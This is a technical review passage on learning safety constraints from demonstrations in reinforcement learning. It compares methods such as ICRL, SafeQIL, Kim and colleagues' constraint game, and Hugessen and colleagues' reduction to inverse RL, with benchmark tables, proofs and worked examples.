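| Method | Goal | Circle | Button | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeQIL | 5.27 / 34.22 | 27.06 / 29.28 | −3.81 / 70.11 | −0.62 / 57.20 |
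| ICRL (A) | 23.21 / 62.60 | 28.36 / 177.88 | 0.31 / 222.01 | 0.00 / 203.10 |
| ICRL (B) | −0.50 / 42.80 | 8.21 / 34.07 | −15.83 / 145.94 | 1.15 / 178.81 |
| VICRL | 21.87 / 62.97 | 26.29 / 5.49 | −14.12 / 34.65 | −9.05 / 55.80 |
| SAC-GAIL | 7.17 / 44.80 | 11.89 / 33.95 | 0.14 / 98.15 | 0.76 / 87.97 |
| SAC, no constraint | 27.47 / 49.15 | 58.81 / 392.20 | 19.49 / 299.27 | 1.50 / 245.36 |
| Human | 11.39 / 0 | 24.28 / 0 | 14.11 / 0 | 7.46 / 0 |

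SafeQIL had a lower mean cost than ICRL on every task, under either setting. It also had a lower cost than SAC-GAIL on every task, but earned less reward on three of the four. In Papadopoulos and Vouros's results, VICRL had a lower cost than SafeQIL on Circle, Button and Push, which contradicts their conclusion that SafeQIL consistently reduces costs relative to both ICRL and VICRL. However, VICRL also earned far less reward on Button and Push. Some of these averages are imprecise because they come from only three seeds. SafeQIL's mean cost on Button was 70, with a standard deviation of 73.

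The human demonstrations show that each task can be done with zero cost, and the only learner that came close was VICRL on Circle. On Goal, ICRL with its own settings incurred more cost than SAC with no constraint, so its feasibility network had not learned where the obstacles were.

SafeQIL's ablations, all on Goal, suggest that its safety comes from the discriminator. Removing the log φ penalty raised the cost from 34 to 45, the highest of any variant. Removing the ceiling on Q, the more original part, lowered the mean cost to 29 but increased the variation between seeds. Removing the demonstration term lowered the cost to 8 and the reward to −3.71, because the learner avoided risk and did little else.

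Penalising the unfamiliar in this way can also reduce the reward on the expert's own route. According to the formula for the ideal discriminator, if the learner's stored states matched the expert's distribution, φ would be 1/2 everywhere on that route, and the blend would cut a task reward of 1 to 0.15. Papadopoulos and Vouros acknowledge a related weakness, that the discriminator may be badly calibrated far from the demonstrations and that the method depends on how well the demonstrations cover the task.

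Nearly every method tended to get worse when the researchers increased the data on Goal and Push to two, four and then eight times the original amount. They suspect that the person at the keyboard changed strategy between recording sessions and so took conflicting actions in similar states. SAC-GAIL partly recovered at eight times the data, while ICRL and VICRL often became more dangerous than the unconstrained baseline. Papadopoulos and Vouros attribute this to the search for one boundary that fits every demonstration.

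## Second view: constraint learning is a game between a policy and a constraint

In the second view, the learner only has to be as safe as the expert, which does not require knowing exactly what the expert avoids. Instead of using the likelihood of the demonstrations, the learner looks for a policy whose constraint cost is no higher than the expert's under any constraint that might be the true one. The tools come from a game-theoretic account of imitation.

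### Imitation as a zero-sum game

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, describe imitation as a game between a learner, who picks a policy π, and an adversary, who picks a function f on state-action pairs. The adversary looks for the function on which learner and expert differ most:

min over π, max over f: J(π, f) − J(π_E, f).

Here π_E is the expert's policy, J is the expected total over an episode of T steps, and f is a penalty with values between −1 and 1. The learner does not know the expert's reward r. But if the adversary's class includes −r, the gap in true reward between the expert and the learner, J(π_E, r) − J(π, r), is at most the largest difference the adversary can find. A learner that keeps this difference below ε per step therefore earns at most εT less than the expert over the episode, for any such r.

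This bound depends on comparing whole trajectories. Suppose one wrong action in the first state sends the learner over a cliff, where it incurs a loss of 1 per step for the rest of the episode. An adversary that compares the learner's own trajectories with the expert's counts every one of those steps, while one that checks the learner's choices only in states the expert visited, as in behavioural cloning, counts a single wrong action. With T = 100 and an average mismatch of 0.001 per step, the worst-case loss is of the order of 0.1 in the first case and 10 in the second. The better guarantee requires the learner to search over whole trajectories, and constraint learning inherits both the guarantee and the search. A tree with 4 actions and 10 steps has about a million trajectories, compared with 40 separate choices if the learner is given one state per level.

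Swamy and colleagues assume that the adversary's class is closed under negation, meaning that it contains −f whenever it contains f. The learner must then keep both J(π, f) − J(π_E, f) and its negative at or below zero, so J(π, f) must equal J(π_E, f) for every f. The value of the game is zero, which the learner achieves by copying the expert. GAIL solves a closely related game whose payoff contains logarithms of the discriminator.

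One way to find an equilibrium is for one player to use a no-regret algorithm while the other always gives its best reply. Regret is the gap between a player's total loss and the loss of the best single choice in hindsight. An algorithm has no regret if the average gap per round goes to zero. *Efficient Interactive Learning* (Swamy, 2026) gives an example with three options. The first has a loss of 1 in odd rounds and 0 in even ones, the second does the reverse, and the third always has a loss of 0.01. A player who switches to the last round's best option incurs a loss of 1 each time, whereas a no-regret player's average loss must end up at about 0.01. Follow-the-regularised-leader is a no-regret algorithm for linear losses. It picks the option that minimises the total loss over all past rounds plus a regulariser, which keeps its choices from changing abruptly.

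### Adding a known reward and a multiplier

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, combine this game with constrained reinforcement learning, in which the adversary controls only the multiplier λ. The task reward r is now known, and the true constraint c* belongs to a known class F_c. The learner has to

maximise J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ J(π_E, c) for every c in F_c.

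If the constraint with the largest excess satisfies the inequality, all the others do too, so one multiplier λ ≥ 0 can price the whole family. Measuring reward relative to the expert's turns the problem into a payoff that the policy minimises and the adversary maximises:

J(π_E, r) − J(π, r) + λ (J(π, c) − J(π_E, c)).

Since J is linear in the function it totals, the terms combine into

max over c and λ, min over π: J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc).

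The order of the players can change because the payoff is linear both in the occupancy measure and in the product λc, which the third view treats as a single learned penalty. Kim and colleagues solve the game in rounds:

1. Under the current constraint c_i, run constrained reinforcement learning with the expert's own cost, J(π_E, c_i), as the budget. The result is a policy π_i.
2. Choose c_{i+1} by follow-the-regularised-leader, so that it maximises the total excess cost of all policies so far over the expert's, minus a regulariser.
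3. After N rounds, keep the constraint that does best on validation data.

The solver in step 1 starts with λ = 0 and adjusts it as in the commuting example, where each policy always took one road and the choice of road kept switching as λ oscillated around 4. The solver returns an equal mixture of all the policies it passed through. In the commuting example, this mixture takes the short road about as often as permitted.

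Anwar and colleagues' ICRL needs a budget as input, while Kim and colleagues measure it from the demonstrations. ICRL also trains its network against samples from the latest policy, whereas in Kim and colleagues' procedure each new constraint has to account for every earlier policy.

| | Imitation | Constrained RL | Constraint learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | demonstrations | r, c and the budget d | r and demonstrations |
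| Adversary picks | f | λ | c and λ |
| Function class | closed under negation | a single c | F_c, convex and compact |
| Inner problem | RL on −f | RL on r − λc | constrained RL on r and c |
| Learner's target | equal the expert on every f | cost at most d | cost at most the expert's under every c |

### Equality, inequality and the choice of class

The main difference is in the last row of the table. Imitation imposes equalities, so it also reproduces the expert's mistakes, whereas constraint learning imposes inequalities, so the learner can earn more reward than the expert.

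Suppose a driver never uses the 10-minute short road. On nine mornings in ten he takes the 14-minute long road, and on the tenth he absent-mindedly follows the 30-minute coastal road. His trips average 15.6 minutes, and so do those of an imitator that matches all three frequencies. If F_c contains only penalties on the short road, the expert's cost is zero, so the learner must avoid the short road too, but it can take the long road every day and average 14 minutes.

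This freedom depends on which functions F_c leaves out. Suppose F_c also contains a penalty of 1 on the long road. The expert's cost under that penalty is 0.9, so the learner may take the long road on at most 90% of mornings. With the short road closed, the learner has to take the coastal road on the remaining 10%, so it copies the expert again. More generally, if F_c contains a separate penalty on each state-action pair, the learner may visit no pair more often than the expert does. In episodes of fixed length, both occupancy measures have the same total, so the learner has to visit every pair exactly as often as the expert.

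Kim and colleagues do not state this consequence, but it is directly relevant to the forbid-only restriction. Their theory lets c take values between −1 and 1, so r − λc can contain bonuses. Allowing negative values does not change the game when episodes have a fixed length, because adding a constant to c raises the learner's cost and the expert's by the same amount. The learner's room to improve on the expert therefore comes from prior knowledge about which constraints are plausible, not from a non-negative cost alone.

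An older result fits this reading. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) studies an expert whose unknown reward is a weighted sum of known features, and shows that the learner may perform substantially better than the expert. The paper restricts the weights to be non-negative, which assumes we know in advance whether each feature is good or bad. The adversary then cannot reverse the sign of a feature, so a learner that does better than the expert on every feature is not penalized for the difference.

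### What the theorem guarantees

Kim and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 concerns the constraints c_1, …, c_N that the procedure produces. Let ε̄ be the constraint player's average regret per round, with payoffs divided by T. Then for at least one of these constraints, the policy π that maximises reward within the expert's cost satisfies

J(π, c*) − J(π_E, c*) ≤ ε̄T and J(π, r) ≥ J(π_E, r).

The learner earns at least the expert's reward, and its true cost exceeds the expert's by an amount that shrinks as regret does. The proof is short:

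1. In every round the budget is the expert's own cost, so the expert's policy is always among the permitted ones. The solver picks the permitted policy with the highest reward, which therefore earns at least as much as the expert.
2. Let ℓ_i(c) = (J(π_i, c) − J(π_E, c)) / T be the excess cost per step of the i-th policy under a constraint c. By the definition of regret, the best fixed constraint in hindsight has an average ℓ_i that exceeds the average of ℓ_i(c_i) by ε̄.
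3. The true constraint c* is in F_c, so it cannot do better than the best in hindsight. The average of ℓ_i(c*) therefore exceeds the average of ℓ_i(c_i) by at most ε̄.
4. Each policy π_i stays within its budget under c_i, so ℓ_i(c_i) ≤ 0. The average of ℓ_i(c*) is therefore at most ε̄.
5. At least one term is no larger than the average. Multiplying it by T gives the bound on cost.

The inequality in step 4 of the paper has the learner and the expert swapped, but the correct version follows from the line before it.

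The proof does not rely on the expert being optimal, a point Kim and colleagues credit to an anonymous reviewer. The expert only has to be safe, whereas the maximum-entropy methods treat the demonstrations as near-optimal behaviour under the constraint.

Other assumptions matter more. F_c must be convex, compact and contain c*. The constrained solver must find an exact solution in every round, but in practice it is a deep reinforcement-learning run that can fail. The proof also treats the expert's expected costs as known, although the learner has only a finite set of demonstrations. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore this source of error.

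The theorem also does not identify which round produced the good policy, and nobody can measure the excess under c* without knowing c*. Drawing one of the N policies at random for each episode would avoid this problem, because by steps 1 and 4 the mixture satisfies both inequalities in expectation. But a mixture of policies does not provide a single constraint that someone could reuse. The guarantee concerns behaviour on the training task, so the learned c can still be quite unlike c*.

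The bound is also loose when there are few rounds. Average regret typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. If the constant were 1, ε̄ would be 0.32 after ten rounds, and the bound on excess cost over 1,000 steps would be 316 units. Kim and colleagues ran 10 rounds on one of their single-task problems and 20 on the other, so evidence that the method works has to come from the experiments.

The code also replaces follow-the-regularised-leader with something familiar. It fits the constraint function by least squares, with a target of 1 on learner samples and −1 on expert samples. If c could take any value at each pair and both data sets had equal weight, the best fit would be

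c = (ρ_π − ρ_E) / (ρ_π + ρ_E) = 1 − 2D,

where D is the ideal discriminator from adversarial imitation. The network's output lies between 0 and 1, so negative values end up at about 0. A pair with D = 0.25 gets a cost of 0.5, and one that only the learner visits gets 1. A pair that the two visit equally often gets 0, where the binary classifier's cost was 1/2. In practice, then, the constraint player in this game is again a classifier of expert and learner samples, with a cut-off that removes the rewards for resembling the expert.

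### Learning a speed limit and a boundary

In the single-task experiments, the simulated Ant earns reward for moving in the positive x direction. One task limits its speed to 0.75, and the other requires its position to satisfy 0.5x − y ≤ 0, which keeps it on one side of a sloping line. Kim and colleagues trained experts with the true constraint, recorded 20 trajectories, and repeated each experiment with 3 seeds. The learned constraint was a linear function of speed in the first task and of position in the second, so the method had to find little more than a threshold or a slope.

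Kim and colleagues kept training stable with several additions. They started each round's policy from a behavioural clone of the expert, used Stooke and colleagues' damped updates for λ, and gave the policy the current value of the constraint function as an extra input. An early, poor constraint can assign the expert such a low cost that no learner could meet the budget, so they also added a margin to the budget and shrank that margin to zero during training.

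They compared the results with their adaptation of a method by Glen Chou and colleagues, which estimates the constraint only once. The original method samples uniformly from all trajectories with more reward than the expert's, which is impractical for runs of 1,000 steps. The adaptation searches for such trajectories with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, starting from a clone of the expert, and then uses the same least-squares fit. The table shows the learner's reward and true cost minus the expert's.

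| Task and method | Error in constraint | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, round 1 | 0.052 | −569.3 | −270.1 |
| Position, round 10 | 0.000 | +72.1 | −133.6 |
| Position, single estimate | 0.311 | −384.8 | +1,958.4 |
| Speed, round 1 | 0.249 | −12.3 | +244.3 |
| Speed, round 10 | 0.006 | +46.8 | +21.6 |
| Speed, single estimate | 0.246 | +28.3 | +134.6 |

By round 10 the method had recovered both constraints almost exactly. On the position task, the learner earned more reward than the expert and incurred less cost. On the speed task, it earned more reward but still incurred slightly more cost than the expert, which the theorem permits. Repeated rounds helped on the speed task, since the first round's error was about the same as the single estimate's. The comparison tells us less about Chou and colleagues' original algorithm, because the adaptation replaced its sampling step.

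Kim and colleagues then made the experts worse by adding Gaussian noise to every action, with a standard deviation of 0.7 on the speed task and 0.5 on the position task. The learned constraints no longer matched the true ones exactly, but the learner still earned more reward than the noisy expert and was just as safe, as the theorem predicts when the expert is safe but suboptimal. An imitation learner that fully matched the expert's behavior would have reproduced the noise.

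### One constraint for many tasks

A constraint learned from a single task can be far too strict. If the policy step rewards entropy, as is common, the learner gives some probability to every state it can reach. The constraint player then again forbids everything not seen in the demonstrations, which may block a new task. To address this, Kim and colleagues use several tasks that share a constraint. For example, a kitchen robot should not break plates whether it is making toast or washing up, but it has to touch plates to wash up and can ignore them when making toast.

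In the multi-task game, each of the K policies has its own reward r^k and multiplier λ^k, but all share a single constraint c. The constraint player maximises the learners' excess cost summed over the K tasks. Penalising harmless behaviour now works against that objective if any expert needed the behaviour, because the penalty also raises that expert's cost. A new task has no expert whose cost could set the budget, so Kim and colleagues set every budget to zero and consider only constraints under which every recorded expert's cost is at most zero.

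They also prove a bound for tasks the learner has never seen. It assumes that tasks are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the class of candidate constraints is finite, the experts' average true cost is at most zero, and every candidate leaves at least one policy within the budget. With enough training tasks, a constraint that permits all the recorded experts will also permit nearly all future ones, and the learner's measured excess cost will be close to its average over new tasks. With high probability, at least one of the learned constraints then gives policies whose average true cost exceeds the experts' by at most ε̄T + 3εT and whose average reward falls short of theirs by at most 2εT. This is a more modest aim than identifying c*, which under Kim and colleagues' geometric condition would require as many distinct optimal experts as there are state-action pairs.

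The required number of tasks grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints, multiplied by (2T)²/ε². For T = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, that factor is 400 million. The dependence on T looks avoidable, since the theorem allows errors of εT and the calculation requires errors of ε, but a factor of 400 would remain. The bound therefore doesn't explain why ten tasks were enough in the experiment, though it does explain why more tasks help.

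For that experiment, Kim and colleagues modified AntMaze, a standard benchmark in which the Ant walks through a maze. In their version, the Ant could pass through walls, but each step inside one incurred a cost of 1. The ten tasks had goals in different cells of the rightmost column, and each run started from the top left or the bottom left. A planner picked waypoints on a 10-by-10 grid and controllers trained in advance moved the Ant between them, so locomotion was not part of the problem. The learner had no access to the real walls. The researchers mapped the learned constraint by averaging the constraint network's output over 100,000 points in each cell and marking the cell as a wall if the average exceeded 0.5.

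In the maps that Kim and colleagues published, the true maze has 36 wall cells and 64 free ones. The network trained on a single task identified all 36 walls but also marked 15 free cells as walls, including seven of the ten goals. Averaging ten networks, each trained on one task, produced 16 false wall cells and blocked six goals. Taking the maximum of the ten produced 33 false wall cells and blocked every goal. One network trained on all ten tasks classified all 100 cells correctly.

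Pooling the data therefore works much better than combining separately learned constraints. With separate training, the data for one goal contain no evidence that a corridor leading to another goal is safe. But the maze does not show that the game is necessary. If the ten experts together crossed every free cell, the crude rule of forbidding whatever no expert did would produce the same map.

The method requires a lot of computation. With the published settings, the inner loop used about 10 million simulated steps on the position task and 4 million on the speed task, and the multi-task version has to solve K such problems in every round.

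### Soft constraints from a growing set of policies

Gaurav and colleagues arrived at a similar alternation from a different direction. They fix the budget d in advance, which costs nothing if c can take any scale, because multiplying both by the same number leaves the constraint unchanged. Their theoretical method keeps a set of policies that starts out empty, and repeats two steps:

1. Find the policy with the highest reward whose cost under c is at most d, and add it to the set.
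2. Choose a new c that makes the cheapest policy in the set as expensive as possible, while keeping the expert's cost at or below d.

Suppose the expert is a driver who uses the short road one morning in four, with d = 0.25 and costs between 0 and 1. At first c is zero, and the best policy takes the short road every morning. The second step raises the short road's cost to 1, the highest value that keeps the expert within the budget. The best policy then takes the short road one morning in four, as the expert does. A method that looks for hard constraints could not represent this driver, because the demonstrations include the behaviour that the constraint limits.

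Gaurav and colleagues' convergence theorem reaches a different conclusion from Kim and colleagues'. If the expert's policy is the only one that achieves its reward, the alternation ends with a policy that generates the same trajectories as the expert, because the method makes every other policy violate the constraint. This guarantees imitation, so the learned policy cannot do better than a careless expert. Gaurav and colleagues expect that, given suboptimal demonstrations, the method would find other constraints that make them optimal. For the driver who sometimes strays onto the coastal road, such a constraint would have to limit the use of the long road.

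The theorem does not cover the practical algorithm, which raises the average cost of a weighted mixture of policies rather than the cost of the lowest-cost policy in the set. The mixture gives more weight to policies that differ from the expert's. The algorithm also avoids Lagrange multipliers, which oscillated in tests. The policy first takes steps that reduce its cost until it is within the budget, then takes steps that increase its reward. The constraint network is penalized in proportion to the amount by which the expert's cost exceeds d.

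On two versions of CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the new method's learned constraints had mean squared errors of 0.02 and 0.08, compared with 0.12 and 0.25 for GAIL-Constraint and 0.21 and 0.27 for ICRL. The new method also had the lowest errors on both gridworlds, at 0.08 and 0.04. On recordings of human drivers on German highways, where nobody knows the true constraint, both baselines assigned high costs to more of the speeds and distances that the drivers had chosen than the new method did. These results, each from 5 seeds, suggest that keeping earlier policies makes the constraint more accurate. However, Gaurav and colleagues did not find clear evidence that the resulting policies are better or worse than those from plain imitation.

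### The mirror problem: known costs and an unknown reward

The same components also solve the reverse problem. *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning* (Shao, Varakantham and Cheng, 2024) considers a learner that can measure costs, such as battery use or entry into a dangerous area, but knows neither the reward nor the cost limit that the expert obeyed. The method keeps GAIL's discriminator as a substitute for the reward and adds the term λ (J(π, c) − J(π_E, c)) to GAIL's minimax objective. The discriminator can encourage or discourage any behavior, while the multiplier λ acts only on the measured cost.

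The extra term would be redundant if the learner matched the expert's occupancy measure exactly, because it would then also have the expert's cost. In practice the match is imperfect, and the learner's cost can be higher. Shao and colleagues tested this on six Safety Gym tasks and six MuJoCo tasks, with 10 expert trajectories and 5 seeds each. GAIL exceeded the expert's average cost on all twelve. On HalfCheetah it recovered 95% of the expert's reward, but its cost was 392 units above the expert's 547.5.

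Shao and colleagues propose three ways to balance the discriminator against the cost:

- CCIL updates λ in the usual way, raising it while the learner costs more than the expert.
- MALM also tunes λ on a held-out 30% of each batch.
- CVAG has no multiplier. It takes a step toward the discriminator's reward if the learner's cost is at or below the expert's, and otherwise a step that reduces cost.

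MALM recovered 81% of the reward on HalfCheetah with no excess cost. It stayed within the expert's cost on six of the twelve tasks, and its largest excess was 13.3. CVAG stayed within the expert's cost on seven tasks, with a largest excess of 4.7, but often recovered less reward. Thus, a discriminator alone did not keep the cost as low as the expert did, and adding a separate cost term largely corrected this. However, the sensors supplied the cost function, so the experiments test only the multiplier's half of the constraint-learning game.

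## Third view: constraint learning is inverse reinforcement learning with a known reward

The constraint game of Kim and colleagues has three nested levels. A player chooses a cost function c, a multiplier λ sets the weight on it, and a policy trains on r − λc. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe this structure as inherently complex because the variables at each level depend on the others. In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) argue that the middle level is unnecessary. λ and c affect the policy only through their product, so a network whose output scale is unrestricted can learn that product directly. With λ absorbed into c, the problem becomes ordinary IRL, except that the task reward r is given and only a correction to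 it, Δr = −c, has to be learned.

### Absorbing the multiplier into the cost

If the constraint network assigns a state-action pair a cost of c = 0.5 and the multiplier is λ = 4, the policy loses 4 × 0.5 = 2 units of reward at that pair. A network that outputs c = 2 has the same effect without a multiplier. A feasibility network can't output 2, because its cost 1 − ζ never exceeds 1. In the commuting example, a penalty of one minute can't outweigh the four minutes that the short road saves, so λ has to increase the penalty.

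Theorem 4.1 of Hugessen and colleagues begins with this scaling result. A convex cone is a convex class of functions that contains λc whenever it contains c, for every λ ≥ 0. The non-negative functions form a convex cone, while the functions with values between 0 and 1 do not. If the cost class F_c is a convex cone, then the three-level problem

max over c and λ, min over π: J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

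has the same value as the two-level problem

max over c, min over π: J(π_E, r − c) − J(π, r − c).

In the proof, setting λ = 1 turns the three-level problem into the two-level one, so the three-level value is at least as high. Conversely, λc is itself in F_c, so every penalty available with a multiplier is also available without one.

In the commute example, let p be the penalty on the short road, in minutes, and suppose the driver always takes the long road. The payoff in the two-level problem is the driver's return of −14 minus the best available return, which is the larger of −14 and −10 − p. The payoff is −4 when p = 0, rises to 0 at p = 4, and stays there. Any penalty of four minutes or more therefore solves the problem, and any penalty above four keeps the learner off the short road. The problem needs no separate budget because the expert's cost J(π_E, c) serves as the budget, as in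 Kim and colleagues' game.

### When costs may take either sign

Theorem 4.1 also contains a stronger claim for linear functions. Suppose the set of policies is compact, and the reward r and the costs all come from the vector space F of functions w · φ(s, a), where φ is a fixed list of bounded features and w is any weight vector. Hugessen and colleagues show that the constraint game then has the same value as an ordinary IRL game in which the adversary picks from F − r, the set formed by subtracting r from every member of F. They conclude that "the ICRL problem is simply an instance of IRL".

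This claim drops the sign restriction, because a vector space that contains c also contains −c. It also means that the task reward has no influence on which policies solve the IRL game, a consequence that Hugessen and colleagues do not draw. The reason is that r belongs to F, so subtracting r from every member of F gives back F. The learner must therefore match the expert's total of every feature, just as in imitation with a class closed under negation. With one feature per road, the learner would copy the absent-minded driver's trips along the coast.

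The linear claim also does more for the policy than for the constraint. Once a policy matches the expert on every feature, the payoff is zero for every c, including one that forbids nothing. Such a pair attains the value of the game, but its c explains the driver's detour only if the policy is also a best reply to r − c. Equal values alone don't guarantee this. (One step of the printed proof treats the achievable feature totals as if each could vary independently, although the frequencies of the roads must sum to one. The conclusion survives, because mixing two occupancy measures gives another valid one.)

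A method meant to improve on the expert must therefore rely on the scaling result and use a cost class that excludes some functions. Non-negative costs are one such class, but as Kim and colleagues' game showed, non-negativity alone allows little improvement on the expert if every state-action pair can have its own penalty.

### What the multiplier was doing

Without λ, Kim and colleagues' bound on excess cost no longer applies, as Hugessen and colleagues acknowledge. The bound requires a compact cost class, and a cone is not compact because any cost function in it can be scaled up without limit. When a policy has a higher cost than the expert's, the constraint player can always do better by choosing a larger penalty, so it has no best response and its regret per round is unbounded. Hugessen and colleagues respond that large neural networks trained by approximate optimisation often fall outside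 the conditions for the bound anyway. This is a fair reply, given that Kim and colleagues' own code replaced the no-regret algorithm with a least-squares fit.

Soft constraints raise a different problem, as with the driver who uses the short road one morning in four. The two-level payoff is −3 + 0.75p up to p = 4 and 1 − 0.25p beyond that, so the solution is a penalty of four minutes. At that penalty the two roads tie, as they did at λ = 4, so maximising the penalised reward doesn't limit the learner to one morning in four. A constrained solver also tracks the expected cost, so it can return a mixture of policies that stays within the budget.

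*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that no choice of reward can remove this problem in general. The counterexample has one state and two actions, each of which the agent may take at most half the time. The only safe policy picks each action with probability one half. Any reward that makes this policy optimal must value the two actions equally, so always taking the first action is also optimal, though unsafe.

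Maximum-entropy IRL, which Hugessen and colleagues use, partly solves this problem because its learner randomises by design. With β = 0.5, as in the earlier commuting calculations, a penalty of about 6.2 minutes makes the learner take the short road on exactly a quarter of mornings. But this penalty depends on both β and the constraint, and a learner without the entropy bonus would avoid the short road altogether.

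With several tasks, a single cost function may not be able to absorb every task's multiplier. Suppose the same driver makes a second journey on which passing the school saves 20 minutes, and again passes it one time in four. Without an entropy bonus, the penalty must be exactly 4 on the first journey and exactly 20 on the second. Lindner and colleagues prove more generally that, even when the rewards are known, there may be no shared penalty that makes every expert optimal. Kim and colleagues point out that this does not affect their multi-task game, because it scales the shared constraint separately for each task. Hard constraints avoid the conflict, since any penalty above 20 keeps the driver away from the school on both journeys.

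Lindner and colleagues also tested a learner that knew the demonstrators' rewards and fitted one shared penalty. In gridworlds that limited how often the agent could visit certain cells, the learner produced unsafe policies even when the test rewards came from the same distribution as the training rewards.

### IRL-Base and IRL-Plus

Hugessen and colleagues train an SAC learner on r − c. After every 5,000 environment steps, they update the cost network with one gradient step that lowers c on expert samples and raises it on the learner's. The network has no sigmoid on its output because the scaling result requires costs that can grow.

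Although the linear claim would allow bonuses, they still try to keep c positive for interpretability and transfer, since a positive cost can only discourage the learner from visiting states that the expert did not visit. The forbid-only restriction is therefore a design choice here rather than a mathematical requirement. They also find an upper limit on c useful because it helps prevent training from diverging.

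The simpler version, IRL-Base, clips the network's output to between 0 and 20 and rescales the rewards by their running mean and variance. Clipping breaks the cone condition, although the rescaling should keep the necessary penalties within range. Clipping can also stop the network from learning. If the raw output for a pair is −3, the clipped cost is 0 and stays at 0 when the raw output changes slightly, so the gradient is zero.

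IRL-Plus makes three changes. The first replaces clipping with a leaky ReLU, an activation function that leaves positive outputs alone and shrinks negative ones without removing their gradient. A squared penalty keeps the expert's costs small, and the network minimises

E_expert[c] − E_π[c] + 0.1 · E_expert[c²].

The signs of the first two terms are reversed in the printed loss, so minimising it would raise the expert's costs. They are correct in the paper's pseudocode. The regulariser of Anwar and colleagues also applies to learner samples. Hugessen and colleagues exclude learner samples from theirs so that costs can grow freely wherever the expert does not go.

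It helps to solve this loss for a single pair, as with the earlier losses. If c can take any value and the learner stays fixed, the minimum is at

c = 5 (ρ_π − ρ_E) / ρ_E.

A pair that the expert and the learner visit equally often gets a cost of 0, as in Kim and colleagues' least-squares fit. With ρ_E = 0.3 and ρ_π = 0.4, the cost is 1.67. For a pair that only the learner visits, there is no minimum, so c keeps rising until the policy stops visiting it. If the expert visits a pair more often than the learner does, the formula gives a negative cost. The leaky ReLU slows the network's movement toward negative costs but does not prevent it, so IRL-Plus can still give the learner a bonus for resembling the expert.

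The second change gives the policy separate critics for reward and cost. Critics are networks that estimate long-run totals, and the policy maximises the reward estimate minus the cost estimate. Lagrangian methods usually have this separation already. It keeps the fixed task reward apart from the cost function, which changes throughout training. Hugessen and colleagues found that training without the cost critic for the first 500,000 steps helped.

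The third change periodically resets the last layer of a network. Deep reinforcement learners tend to adapt less easily as training goes on. Here the true reward is available from the first step while the cost is still being learned, so early training may commit the learner to the unconstrained policy. With separate critics, the resets apply only to the cost critic, so the reward critic keeps what it has learned.

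### The benchmark comparison

The test tasks come from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) added a limit on the horizontal position x to five simulated control tasks. They measured the feasible reward, which is what a policy collects before its first violation, and the violation rate, which is the share of episodes with at least one violation. In their paper, MECL is maximum-entropy ICRL and GACL is GAIL-Constraint. Each cell below gives the feasible reward and then the violation rate from their own tests, which predate IRL-Base and IRL-Plus.

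| Task | Allowed region | MECL | GACL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | x ≥ −3 | 3,020 / 40% | 3,480 / 0% |
| Ant | x ≥ −3 | 8,550 / 0% | 7,210 / 0% |
| Inverted Pendulum | x ≥ −0.015 | 1.02 / 73% | 0.85 / 100% |
| Walker | x ≥ −3 | 127 / 19% | 28.4 / 0% |
| Swimmer | x ≤ 0.5 | 63.7 / 88% | 578 / 42% |

Neither method is consistently better, which counts against the multiplier being essential. GACL trains its policy on r + log ζ, and −log ζ can take any positive value, so its policy step already has the two-level form. For example, an output of ζ = 0.135 acts as a cost of 2. GACL differs from Hugessen and colleagues' method mainly in training its network with a discriminator's cross-entropy instead of the difference in average cost.

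Hugessen and colleagues reran MECL and GACL with the benchmark's code and settings and compared them with their own two methods. They trained with five seeds, ran their own methods for 5 million steps, and averaged each run over its last 50 test episodes. They then divided feasible rewards by the expert's, pooled the five tasks, and computed the mean, the median, the interquartile mean (the mean of the middle half of the scores), and the optimality gap (how far the scores fall short of a target).

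IRL-Base had significantly fewer violations than MECL on all but one of these statistics. Its feasible rewards were generally higher too, but not always significantly. Compared with GACL, it earned about the same reward and generally violated the constraint less. IRL-Plus earned significantly more feasible reward than MECL on all four statistics and had a significantly lower violation rate on three. It also beat GACL on most measures; the main exception was the median.

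Most of the improvement from IRL-Base to IRL-Plus came from replacing clipping with the leaky ReLU and the squared penalty. This change raised feasible reward significantly on three of the four statistics, with the largest effect on Walker. Violations also increased slightly, but not significantly. Separate critics alone slightly reduced the reward, and resets alone slightly increased violations. Together they gave a marginal gain overall and a clearer one on Inverted Pendulum and Half-Cheetah, though results in those two environments varied widely between seeds.

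The results also differed between tasks, which the pooled figures don't show. On three of the five, at least one version of the new method earned clearly more reward than MECL with a comparable violation rate. On the other two, the confidence intervals overlapped on both measures. Hugessen and colleagues call the variance substantial and say that performance on Inverted Pendulum in particular still needs to improve.

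More seriously, the comparison changes the reinforcement-learning algorithm along with the treatment of λ. The new methods use SAC, which reuses stored experience, whereas MECL and GACL use PPO, which learns from fresh samples. Hugessen and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by building a Lagrangian version of ICRL on SAC. They tested six combinations of learning rates for 3 million steps, and none worked consistently across the tasks. But they left out the behavioural cloning and other aids that Kim and colleagues used to stabilise training, so this failure doesn't show that a well-tuned Lagrangian method would do worse than the new methods. They conclude only that some implementations of IRL can compete with ICRL.

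The case for the reduction is stronger on practical grounds than on scores. Earlier ICRL methods needed many task-specific settings. Hugessen and colleagues tuned only the cost network's learning rate for each task, trying two values, and kept all other settings the same. They also report competitive results when some demonstrations violate the constraint, and claim that the learned cost transfers to new tasks as well as one learned with a multiplier.

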